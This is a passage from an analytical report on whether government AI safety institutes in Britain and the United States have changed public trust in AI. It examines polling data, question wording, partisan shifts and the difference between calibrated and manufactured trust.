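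In this model, AI stayed safe and widely used only when penalties for unsafe products exceeded the extra cost of safety and checking was easy enough for users to keep doing it occasionally. An institute could make checking easier by publishing results that ordinary people understand. It could also do harm if people took its existence as a reason to stop checking. *Regulation and Trust* (Rangoni, Levi-Faur and Verhoest, 2026), which covers other kinds of regulation, reports that regulation and trust often reinforce each other, though the relationship can change over time.

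### When precautions alarm people

When a council fences a pond, parents may feel safer, or they may worry that someone has fallen in. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested which reaction is more common when the precautions are against radiation from mobile phones and their masts. Scientists had not shown that this radiation harmed health but could not rule out harm, and several European governments had taken precautions partly to calm the public.

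In their first experiment, 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck read that an international commission considered existing exposure limits adequate. Three of the four groups also read about a precaution: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from places such as schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's tenfold tightening of its limits in some areas. Everyone then rated how threatened they felt, from 1 to 7. On average, these three groups felt more threatened than the fourth, although the difference for keeping exposure low fell just short of statistical significance. Half the participants also read that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient, but this made no measurable difference. People apparently responded more to the authorities' actions than to scientists' doubts.

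In the second experiment, some of the 84 participants read that local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts went. They trusted the protection of public health less than the others did, but they did not feel significantly more threatened.

Later work weakened the evidence that precautions can alarm people. Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues questioned 639 people at two Swiss universities for *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (2006), which again found that precautions could raise concern and did not improve trust. *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013), a larger study in nine countries, found smaller and less consistent effects, but still no sign that precautions reassure people.

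An AI institute would probably cause less alarm than these precautions did. Most people who have heard of AI have also heard warnings about it, so they learn little new from the existence of a testing body. Testing also differs from a precaution such as moving a mast, and may seem more like the commission's statement that the limits were adequate. Still, the experiments are evidence that visible government action does not automatically reassure people.

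Bad news from an institute probably threatens trust more than the institute's existence does. An institute that does its job finds faults and, if it is open, publishes them. Lai and colleagues, citing the psychologist Paul Slovic, note that trust is easier to destroy than to rebuild. Nine favourable reports and one alarming one could therefore leave people less trusting than no reports at all. If the institute withheld the alarming report, it would lose the openness on which Australia's ministers based their claim about public confidence.

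### Whether more trust is the right goal

If honest testing can lower trust, a government that wants more trust has a reason to prefer less honest testing. In *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, Busuioc and Maggetti warn of "manufactured trust", which governments and companies create by trying to maximise trust regardless of how well the systems perform. They regard some scepticism as healthy because it keeps pressure on the people who build and use AI. In their 2026 article *Worthy of Trust?*, summarised in *Conditional Values*, they argue for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with trustworthiness.

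In *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) similarly argued that the aim in public life generally should be more trustworthiness, with trust going to those who deserve it. She also doubts that polls measure trust well. In Times Higher Education's *Onora O'Neill*, she observed that people may tell a pollster they distrust hospital consultants and then be cross when their operation is delayed.

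Misplaced trust can do harm, as a Dutch case shows. The tax authorities used a self-learning algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and it proved to be biased against ethnic minorities and people on lower incomes, as Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024) recount in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*. Persuading parents to trust the system would have made matters worse. People can be persuaded to trust a system without evidence that it is good. According to *Earned, Not Manufactured*, people often trust chatbots because of humanlike cues and design choices that work whether or not the product meets any standard.

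The reply is that distrust also does harm. Kara, writing for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, points out that people may reject or fear even highly trustworthy systems if they do not trust them. If patients refuse a scanning tool that finds tumours reliably, some will be diagnosed later than necessary. *Artificial intelligence technology, public trust, and effective governance* (2025) adds that governments need public trust to govern a new technology effectively.

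This reply is a good argument for raising trust in the scanning tool, and calibrated trust already allows for that because the tool deserves it. It doesn't justify raising trust in AI across the board. The two sides can still disagree about whether people trust AI too little or too much, and the answer surely varies by system. They can also disagree about who decides what counts as trustworthy, since a regulator may accept a risk that the person exposed to it would not. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, criticise the EU for oversimplifying trust by treating AI as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable.

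If success means better-calibrated trust, an institute can succeed even when average trust falls. Suppose half the public trusts each of two chatbots. An institute then reports that one protects private data well and the other leaks it, and trust rises to 60% for the first and falls to 30% for the second. Average trust has dropped from 50% to 45%, which would look like a failure in a poll about "AI", although people now have a better idea of which chatbot to rely on.

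## Whom people say they trust to oversee AI

Large majorities in Britain and the United States want someone to oversee AI. Support for particular overseers is much lower, and in the one British poll on the AI Security Institute, more than half of people had no view of it.

### How many people want oversight

The most detailed American study comes from RAND, a research organisation. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 through RAND's standing survey panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. They asked how important it was that the most capable AI systems, meaning those that match or exceed human abilities, "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity", and gave the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples. On a ten-point scale, 48% answered 10,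 and 78% answered 6 or higher.

Three later polls found similar support for more specific proposals. The Ada Lovelace Institute published a British poll in December 2025, and CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported its main result. The two American polls are *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Quinnipiac University Poll.

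| Poll | Date and sample | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | September 2025, 1,928 UK adults | An independent AI regulator with enforcement powers | 89% |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 US adults | Independent review of the most powerful systems before release | 89% |
| Verasight | Same survey | Public disclosure of companies' safety test results | 89% |
| Verasight | Same survey | Federal power to block the release of a risky system | 80% |
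| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% |

The wording of these questions makes it easy to say yes. Few people would object to a "responsible entity", and "independent" describes a body favorably. Verasight's published answers on disclosure range from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" and add up to 100%, so they include no category for people who had no view.

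Still, wording can't explain all of the support. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development as a drawback, and only 9% opposed the standards. Fathom, an American non-profit that works on AI governance, did the same in early 2026. In its *AI Governance*, 86% still thought it important to verify that AI is safe when the question added "even if it slows innovation".

Support is weaker when people have to choose between two reasonable options. When Fathom asked about products for children, people were split between checking AI before launch and allowing a faster launch with monitoring afterwards, according to its summary of the same survey. This matters for safety institutes because much of their work is testing before release. The Ada Lovelace and Turing survey of late 2024 also found a smaller majority than the 89% in the table, with 58% saying that an independent regulator should be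 responsible for AI safety, according to NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)*. The two British figures come from different questions and samples, so they don't show that support grew by 31 points in a year.

### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

In its second question, RAND asked people whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They could choose one of seven answers, shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above".

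"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, and private firms and the US government each had moderate support. The preference for partnerships is a little surprising, because 72% of the same sample rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 72% rated their concern about China leading similarly.

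Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion. That is plausible, but people who have thought about it and trust nobody on the list could also choose that answer. A separate "don't know" option would have distinguished the two groups. The OECD's "very skeptical" label also combines them.

The study's statistical model offers some help. It estimates how a person's other answers and characteristics relate to the odds of choosing each option over "none of the above", while holding the rest constant. For each extra point on the importance of monitoring AI, the model gives these coefficients:

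| Option | Coefficient | Odds after a five-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 0.208 | 2.8 times as high |
| US government | 0.111 | 1.7 times as high |
| Public-private partnership | 0.023 | No clear change |
| Private firms | −0.097 | 0.6 times as high |
| No oversight necessary | −0.314 | 0.2 times as high |

The last column is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of five times the coefficient. For the multinational partnership, this is *e* to the power of 1.04, or 2.8. If, among people who rate monitoring at 5, 50 choose a multinational partnership for every 100 who choose "none of the above", then about 141 would do so for every 100 among otherwise similar people who rate it at 10. For the US government, starting from the same 50 per 100, the number would rise to about 87.

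Americans who care more about monitoring AI are more willing to trust their government with it, but the increase in trust is larger for international bodies. People who worry more about China leading in AI lean towards trusting the US government and private firms.

People who put more weight on American leadership in AI were more likely to choose any of the named options. People with household incomes above $50,000 were more likely than the poorest group to choose either kind of partnership. Both results are consistent with "none of the above" attracting people who had thought less about AI policy, or people who feel let down by institutions in general, and the model doesn't show which explanation is right.

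The phrase "manage and operate" is a bigger problem for judging safety institutes. Sargent and colleagues chose it because they expected people to find a question worded this way easier to answer than an abstract one about how to govern AI. But an institute doesn't manage or operate the AI it tests, so someone could prefer a multinational partnership to run the most advanced systems and still want American officials to test them.

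The list of answers also didn't include an independent regulator or expert body, which do well in other polls. A respondent who wanted something like a safety institute would have had to choose "U.S. Government", interpret "public-private partnership" loosely or pick "none of the above".

### Experts, agencies and politicians

Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) uses a question about trust that fits the institutes better. Fathom interviewed 2,036 people between 28 August and 4 September 2025 and asked how much they trusted each of several groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". It counted "a lot" and "some" as trust. The other possible answers were "not too much", "not at all" and "don't know".

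Independent experts came first with 56%, followed by independent organisations (54%), non-profits (51%), technology companies that develop AI (50%), state agencies (44%) and federal agencies (42%). Elected officials in Washington came last with 35%.

Fathom's executive summary gives the 35% as trust in "the federal government", which has caused some confusion because the figure is about politicians. The next wave, which ran from 29 January to 4 February 2026 according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, found that 51% trusted federal agencies. The 16-point difference therefore doesn't show that trust rose in the five months between the waves. The table compares the same groups in both waves. Its last column shows what the 2025 figures would have been without the people who answered "don't know".

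| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points | 2025 without "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 56% | 71% | +15 | 63% |
| Technology companies | 50% | 61% | +11 | 54% |
| Federal agencies | 42% | 51% | +9 | 46% |
| Elected officials | 35% | 37% | +2 | 39% |

The first three rises are too large to be chance, but they may not mean that Americans became more trusting, because the question may have changed. Fathom describes the 2026 question both as whom people trust to govern AI and as whom they trust to ensure guardrails. The second description is close to the 2025 wording, but Fathom doesn't give the full question in either place or say whether people could answer "don't know". If the 2026 survey dropped that option, the change could explain about half of the rise for federal agencies and for experts, and about a third of the rise for companies.

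The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Axios reports that people in the 2026 survey first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, including holding companies accountable and checking AI against standards. If the question about trust came later, people may have had those ideas in mind when they answered it.

The people surveyed in 2026 also seem to have been more positive about AI. In 2025, 48% used AI at least weekly, and by early 2026 nearly two-thirds did. The share who felt mainly concerned about AI fell from 33% to 23% over the same five months. Some of this change is probably real, since AI use was growing quickly, but an online survey can easily recruit more AI enthusiasts one year than the next. A more positive sample would explain the higher trust in everyone except politicians at least as well as anything the government did.

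The ranking of the groups is more reliable than the level of trust in each, because the same sample rated them all under the same question wording. Fathom says the order has held in all three of its survey waves since 2024. However, Fathom has an interest in the result, since it promotes independent organisations that would verify AI systems. Its survey also described the experts favourably, as "independent", knowledgeable about the subject, and including people from groups that represent the public interest, but gave no such description of "federal government agencies".

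People could see the American institute as a group of experts or as another government agency, since it employs specialists but began inside the Commerce Department. Going by Fathom's 2026 figures, about 71% might trust it in the first case and 51% in the second. These figures are rough guides at best, but the 20-point gap suggests that an institute's perceived independence could greatly affect how many people trust it.

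People in Fathom's focus groups worried that government was too slow to keep up with AI and knew too little about it. One Democratic voter in California said, "Our legislators aren't AI experts". A government institute full of AI researchers is a reasonable answer to that complaint, at least for people who have heard of the institute.

### Trust in AI companies depends heavily on the poll

People who distrust AI companies have a reason to want outside testers. In polls, many people say they want outside testing, but the share varies widely from poll to poll.

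Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 24% of Americans had "a lot" or "some" trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none. Earlier that year, Fathom had found that 61% trusted the companies themselves, and its previous wave had used nearly the same answer options. Events may explain part of the 37-point gap, because Quinnipiac published its poll after a run of warnings about AI agents acting on their own. The questions also differed. Fathom asked about trust in companies for one task, while Quinnipiac asked about trust in their leaders in general. People may think that a company's engineers will build decent safeguards and still have a low opinion of its chief executive.

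Verasight asked people about a particular model made by Anthropic: "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Thirty percent chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

This question comes closer than any other in these polls to what a safety institute does, and more than half of people declined to answer it. In the same survey, 89% sided with independent review before release. People evidently find it much easier to approve of checking in general than to say who should check a real model. Those who did choose favoured the government by about two to one, which is encouraging for a government tester. But the only other option was a company judging its own product, and people might well have preferred an independent body to both.

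In the same survey, 49% of respondents said the government should have the final say when it and AI companies disagree about safety, 16% said the companies should, and 35% were unsure. More people had a view on this broader question, probably because it required no knowledge of a particular case.

### Wanting an overseer without trusting one

People may want oversight because they distrust everyone involved, including the government that would provide it. Similarly, someone can want their town to have a food inspector and still think the current one is useless.

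British polling suggests that many people want stronger AI laws but distrust the government's ability to control AI. *UK Compass*, a report on public attitudes by the research group Diffusion, used a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults conducted between 27 November and 19 December 2025. In the survey, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, and 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, so at least 65% held both views. Only 18% had any trust in the government on this.

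The Ada Lovelace Institute's own poll had similar results. In it, 89% wanted an independent regulator and 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest, according to TechRound.

A policy researcher in one of Diffusion's focus groups explained why the two views are compatible. She argued that only government can make rules, so "we have to demand that government become capable of making the rules". She saw giving up on rules because government had disappointed people as surrender. A civil servant in the same study complained that AI advisory bodies were full of people from the leading AI companies. That suspicion could easily extend to an institute that depends on those companies for access to their models.

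For the same reason, support for regulation is a poor measure of trust. After a scandal, more people might want a strong regulator and fewer might trust the government or AI. A researcher who used support for oversight as a sign of trust would then report an improvement when trust had fallen. Conversely, if an institute reassured people, some of them might see less need for new laws, and support for oversight could fall because the institute had succeeded.

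Campaigners for regulation often predict the effects of oversight from the public's demand for it. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, argues that making AI "safe before sale" is essential for building public confidence. Nuala Polo, her colleague at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told TechRound that people are less likely to adopt new technologies when they don't trust government policy to protect them. Both claims are plausible, but polls of what people want can't test them, because people are often wrong about what would change their minds.

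NatCen reports that in the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, 65% said they would be more comfortable if they could appeal to a human against an AI decision, and 61% if they could see how AI decisions are made. Safety institutes provide neither. For example, someone denied a loan by an algorithm can't ask the AI Security Institute to review the case.

In the United States, trust in an overseer also depends on who is president. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) compared surveys from 2024 and 2026, before and after Donald Trump returned to office. The share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Fathom's 2025 results on AI were close to the 2026 figures, with 50% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats trusting federal agencies to ensure guardrails.

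National averages can hide such a reversal. If AP-NORC had surveyed equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and nobody else, its average would have fallen only from 49% to 45%, even though one party's figure rose by 23 points and the other's fell by 31. Fathom described trust in federal agencies as essentially unchanged between 2024 and 2025, but that average may hide a similar reversal. An American study of the institute's effect would therefore need to report the parties separately. Trust in independent experts differed much less between the parties, at 59% among Democrats and 56% among Republicans.

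### Do people know the institutes exist?

The polls cited so far ask about types of overseer. A search for British polls that name Britain's AI institute found two, and neither asked whether people had heard of it or trusted it. The search did not cover the United States or other countries, so polls that name their institutes may exist. No survey found for this report directly measured whether any institute had changed public trust in AI.

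The earlier British poll is a YouGov survey of 2,344 UK adults on 16 and 17 January 2025 (ControlAI, *2025 Poll Results*, 2025). ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned it a month before the AI Safety Institute changed its name. In the survey, 74% supported making the institute a regulator and 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the institute. These figures are about as high as those for unnamed overseers, which suggests that naming the institute made little difference, and some respondents may have supported giving it new powers without having heard of it before.

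The second is Diffusion's December 2025 survey of whether people viewed a range of organisations favourably or unfavourably. According to its *UK AI Compass Report*, 19% had a favourable view of the AI Security Institute, 27% had an unfavourable view and 54% were unsure. That was the highest unsure share for any organisation on the list, followed by 37% for business lobby groups. The share for the BBC was 6%.

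Diffusion concludes that the institute is virtually unknown to the public. The 54% figure is consistent with that but doesn't measure awareness, since some people may have been unsure despite having heard of the institute, or given a view without having heard of it.

The results for different kinds of people suggest that many were guessing. Diffusion sorted respondents into six groups by their attitudes to AI. The table shows each group's net rating (favourable share minus unfavourable share) for four kinds of organisation.

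| Group | AI Security Institute | Local government | AI companies | Independent regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | +27 | −8 | +47 | +37 |
| Hopeful Regulators | +18 | −3 | +37 | +34 |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | −2 | −12 | −49 | +44 |
| Uncertain Middle | −22 | −32 | −38 | +7 |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | −23 | −32 | −40 | +21 |
| Alarmed Populists | −33 | −33 | −73 | +13 |

The groups that view the institute most favorably also view their local councils most favorably, and they are the only groups that view AI companies favorably. The institute's work has nothing to do with local councils, so if people had judged it on its record, there would be little reason to expect the two ratings to be related. The pattern makes sense if many answers are non-attitudes that reflect general feelings about technology and officials. Six groups are too few to prove this, and people who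 trust institutions in general might also have learned more about the institute.

Independent regulators had a net rating of +26 across the whole sample, compared with −8 for the institute. Diffusion takes this as evidence that the public would prefer an independent regulator with legal powers. That may be true, but the comparison is unfair to the institute because it sets a named body that few people seem to know against a flattering generic description. A fairer test would compare the institute with named regulators, or "independent AI testers" with "independent regulators".

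According to a summary page for the same study, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, 78% want the AI Security Institute, "or similar", to have real powers. But in the full report, the 78% chose a statement about government having powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, so this is another result about oversight in general.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a sense of how well known such a body can become. It has existed in some form since 1984, can fine organisations, and handles complaints from the public. In the ICO's *Public Attitudes on Information Rights Survey 2025* (2025), 57% of respondents said they were aware of the ICO, up from 53% a year earlier, but only 26% clearly understood what it does. The polling company Savanta surveyed 8,019 people online in January and February 2025, and the sample excluded the roughly 7%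 of adults with little or no digital familiarity.

The share with a clear understanding was 22% in 2024, and ICO (2026) reports 29% for 2025/26 in what appears to be the same series. That report labels the measure "awareness of the ICO and confidence in what we do", so a reader who saw only the label might mistake a rise in knowledge for a rise in trust. The ICO also reports that 62% of the organisations that handle personal data, which it regulates, were aware of it in 2025/26.

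The ICO is four decades old, and just over half of British adults who are online recognise its name. About a quarter know what it is for. The AI Security Institute is three years old, has had two names and writes mostly for specialists, yet 46% of people gave Diffusion an opinion of it. The share of people with an informed view of the institute is unlikely to exceed the share who understand the ICO. If only a few per cent had heard of the institute, any effect on national opinion would be small.

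The ICO survey also asked where people had come across the regulator. The most common answer was the news (27%), followed by workplace training (16%) and social media (15%). Millions of British employees have to take data protection training, which introduces the ICO to people who would never look for it. The AI Security Institute has no comparable training to introduce it, so it depends much more on the news, where a dangerous flaw in a popular chatbot is likely to get far more attention than a clean test result.

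## Opinion in Britain and the United States before and after the institutes

British opinion of AI hardly changed in the months after the AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023, but it was clearly more negative by the summer of 2026. In the United States, confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell slightly between 2024 and 2026, the net result of two much larger changes in opposite directions. Neither trend supports the expectation that an institute would build trust, but so much else happened in these years that the figures alone can't show what effect the institutes had.

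Most surveys covering the period ask whether AI brings more risks or more benefits, which isn't quite a question about trust. Someone can think cars are risky and still drive one every day. But people who come to see more risk in AI are probably less willing to rely on it, so these questions are a usable substitute.

### British views of risks and benefits

According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), the share of UK adults who think AI has more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who see more benefits than risks fell from 38% to 34%. The 2026 figures come from a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 adults from 12 to 15 June (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, *AI*, 2026).

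The 2023 figures probably come from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023). Deltapoll questioned 1,090 UK adults for this government body between 9 and 13 October 2023. The polling company, month and subject match, and the most common answer in the UK was "more risks than benefits". If this is the right survey, it is a good baseline because it ended about two weeks before Sunak announced the institute.

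The 4-point rise is on the edge of what the surveys can detect, because with samples of these sizes, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 3 or 4 points. The 2023 survey also asked about biological weapons, loss of human control and extinction. If those questions came first, they may have made people gloomier when they weighed risks against benefits, and the true rise since then would be larger than 4 points.

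In the same 2023 survey, 62% of UK respondents supported a government-backed AI safety institute that would evaluate powerful AI. The idea was popular before the institute had tested anything, so later support for the institute is not evidence that people have noticed its work.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency, has a longer series with larger samples. It randomly samples people who answered its earlier surveys, and 3,510 took part in June 2026. The table shows the trend from ONS (2026) alongside an ONS (2023) reading from before the institute opened. The November 2023 and August 2024 figures in the middle row were calculated by subtraction.

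| View of AI | July–October 2023 | November 2023 | August 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More risks than benefits | 28% | 26% | 25% | 38% |
| Equal, or more benefits | 57% | 62% | 65% | 56% |
| Don't know | 16% | 12% | 10% | 5% |

By August 2024, about nine months after the institute was founded, the share of people who saw AI as balanced or beneficial was 8 points higher than in the summer of 2023, and the share who saw mainly risks was slightly lower. By June 2026 that gain had disappeared, and the share seeing mainly risks had risen by 13 points. People who had previously answered "don't know" can't account for the whole rise, because that group shrank by only 5 points over the same period.

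The King's and ONS figures for autumn 2023 are 20 points apart, probably because ONS let people say that risks and benefits were equal. In 2023, 43% chose that answer. In the King's figures, only 14% fell outside the two opposing answers in either year. Both series show opinion getting worse, but a starting point from one can't be compared with an end point from the other.

ONS also asked people whether AI would benefit them personally. The share who agreed rose from 32% in the summer of 2023 to 38% in November, and the share who disagreed fell from 19% to 14%. This shift is weak evidence that the institute improved opinion, because ONS changed its description of AI on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened. The new description dropped self-driving vehicles from its examples and added virtual assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which most people probably find less frightening.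 ONS starts its published trend in November 2023, and the summer reading is best treated as a rough guide.

Self-driving vehicles returned to the description in November 2024, so the change in wording could also explain part of the later decline in opinion. It can't explain all of it, because the share who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 20% in August 2025 to 27% in June 2026, while the description stayed the same.

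Between 2023 and 2026, the share of people who said AI could make it hard to tell whether news was fake rose from 68% to 81%. Worry about the use of personal data without consent rose from 72% to 77%, and worry about cybercrime from 60% to 63%. A simple explanation for the larger rise in worry about fake news is that people had seen a lot of fake pictures and videos by 2026. A more generous reading is that the British institute slowed the rise in worry about cybercrime, since it works on cyber risks and does very little about fake news.

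Ipsos' *Public Trust in AI* (2024) has the closest pair of surveys before and after the UK institute's founding. Ipsos questioned 5,098 UK adults in September 2023 and 5,150 in March 2024, from a panel recruited at random by address. It found that 39% saw AI as more of a risk for British society and 19% as more of an opportunity, with no significant change between the surveys. Samples this large would usually reveal a change of more than 2 or 3 points, so the institute's opening had no large, immediate effect on how people saw AI's risks. A slower effect is still possible, because the institute was under five months old in March 2024 and few people can have heard of it.

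### The British government's tracker

The British government has run a tracking survey of public attitudes to data and AI since 2021. For wave 3, reported in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), the polling company Savanta interviewed 4,225 people online between 11 and 23 August 2023. For wave 4, it interviewed 4,947 people online from July to 16 August 2024. Each wave also included about 200 telephone interviews with people who rarely use digital technology.

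Both waves asked people how far they trusted various organisations "to act in your best interest". According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), trust in the government rose from 31% to 38%. Trust in the National Health Service stayed at 85%, and trust in social media companies stayed about the same, at 33%.

Trust in the government rose by 7 points during the institute's first year, but the institute may not be the reason. A general election on 4 July 2024 replaced a Conservative government with a Labour one, and interviews for wave 4 began later that month, so many people were rating a different government.

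Questions that the institute could hardly have affected can help decide between the two explanations. The tracker asked about five ways in which the government might handle people's data, and trust rose by 4 to 6 points on every one. They included letting people make decisions about how their data is used, which has nothing to do with testing advanced AI models. Trust in big technology companies to do the same five things did not change. If people's trust in the institute had carried over to the industry it tests, trust in the companies should have risen too. A new government would raise trust in everything the government does and leave trust in companies unchanged, which is the pattern Savanta found. This evidence is indirect because the questions are about data and not AI, but it supports the election explanation fairly clearly.

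The tracker contains a trap for anyone who wants to know about AI itself. In wave 3, 14% expected AI to have a positive impact on society. In wave 4 it was 43%. Between the waves, the government had changed what counts as positive on its scale from 0 to 10:

| Label | Scores in wave 3 | Result | Scores in wave 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 8–10 | 14% | 6–10 | 43% |
| Neutral | 4–7 | 58% | 5 | About 20% |
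| Negative | 0–3 | 25% | 0–4 | 33% |

Someone who scored AI at 6 in both years was counted as neutral in the first and positive in the second. The wave 4 report mentions the new categories in a footnote, but a reader who compared only the two reports' headline figures would see a 29-point rise in optimism during the institute's first year. Some other questions kept their wording and categories. For example, 51% expected AI to have a positive impact on healthcare in 2023 and 52% did in 2024, which is no real change.

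### American confidence in the government and companies

The US institute dates from November 2023, but the most useful American series on public opinion, from the Pew Research Center, starts in 2024. It spans a change of president and the institute's change of mission in June 2025, but cannot be used to compare opinion before and after the institute opened.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the shares of adults with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew ran the second survey from 17 to 23 February 2026. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it. Pew's international survey of 2025 asked a different question, so its figures don't belong in this trend.

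| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The government to regulate AI | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Distrust of the government rose by 5 points overall, but it rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. The obvious explanation is that Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump was president in 2026. The institute's tests and papers were the same for both parties, so they do not explain the difference. The same changes would probably have occurred if the United States had never set up an institute.

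A little algebra shows how hard it is to find an institute's effect underneath such a reversal. Suppose each party's change has two parts. One is a shift *c* that affects everybody equally, and any effect of the institute would be in there. The other is a partisan shift *p*, which raises distrust among Democrats and lowers it by the same amount among Republicans. Then:

c + p = 20

c − p = −9

Adding the two equations gives *c* = 5.5, so *p* = 14.5. Under this assumption, distrust rose by about 5.5 points for reasons unrelated to party.

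The two partisan shifts could easily be unequal, because people may lose trust faster when their side loses office than they gain it when their side wins. If Trump's return lowered confidence in the government by 20 points among Democrats and raised it by 9 among Republicans, *c* is zero. AP-NORC's figures for trust in federal agencies in general suggest a similar imbalance, with a fall of 31 points among Democrats and a rise of 23 among Republicans. The same calculation gives a common fall of 4 points. Most federal agencies have nothing to do with AI, so Pew's common fall of 5.5 points on AI is not much more than one would expect from the general decline in trust.

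Confidence in companies also switched by party, though by less. The companies' ownership hadn't changed, but many people may have come to associate them with the new administration. The changes cancelled out, so the total stayed at 59%.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens, conducted in February and March 2026, on whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. The parties differed much less on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, with 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saying it had.

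Two polls from the autumn of 2026 found that Americans were worried about AI, but only one measured a change. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Of those polled, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. Only 11% said the impact was positive. The poll's margin of error was plus or minus 3 points. If the August poll was about as large, the margin of error for the difference is about 4 points, so the 3-point rise could be due to chance.

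In the other poll, by AP-NORC, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the speed was about right and 8% that it was too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published on 8 October. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Overall, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. These figures cover one month, so they can't show whether opinion had improved or worsened.

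### Other things that changed opinion

Each of the following could be mistaken for an effect of the institutes or could hide one. Some could make the institutes' effect on trust look more positive than it was, and others more negative.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a year before the first institutes, and British opinion of AI worsened over the following months. In the government's tracker, the share expecting AI to harm society, measured on the same scale, rose from 20% in the summer of 2022 to 25% in August 2023. The share expecting a positive impact on healthcare fell from 57% to 51%. Respondents also gave one word for how they feel about AI, and "scary" made up about 9% of valid answers in 2022, 12% in 2023 and 14% in 2024.

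Hopes for healthcare fell by 5 points between 2022 and 2024, but the whole fall came before the institute existed, so comparing only those two years could lead an analyst to blame the institute wrongly. A comparison that starts in the autumn of 2023 could instead give the institute too much credit, because worry about AI may have been unusually high then. In wave 3, 34% of people put losing control of AI among its greatest risks, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation thought this probably reflected how prominent such warnings had been in the preceding months. Governments tend to set up safety bodies when people are worried, and that worry may later ease whatever those bodies do. This could partly explain the small improvement in the ONS figures up to August 2024.

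In Britain, the 2024 election made the institute's first year look better than it was. In the United States, Trump's return made the institute look bad among Democrats and good among Republicans. Answers to survey questions about "the government" are more sensitive to elections than answers to questions about AI systems.

In the tracker, the share of British adults using chatbots at least monthly in their personal lives rose from 34% in 2023 to 40% in 2024. The Independent reported that people who use AI regularly also tend to trust it more, citing a 2025 survey of 3,727 UK adults for the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*.

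Average trust in AI can rise because more people use it, even if the institutes have no effect. For example, if 60% of regular users and 30% of everyone else trust AI, an increase in regular users from 34% to 40% of the population would raise average trust by nearly 2 points, provided new users become as trusting as the old ones. Crediting the institutes with this rise would overstate their success. The size of the effect depends on whether using AI makes people trust it or whether the people who use it are those who already trust it. In the same survey, 38% gave distrust of AI's output as the main obstacle to using it, which suggests that trust has at least some influence on use.

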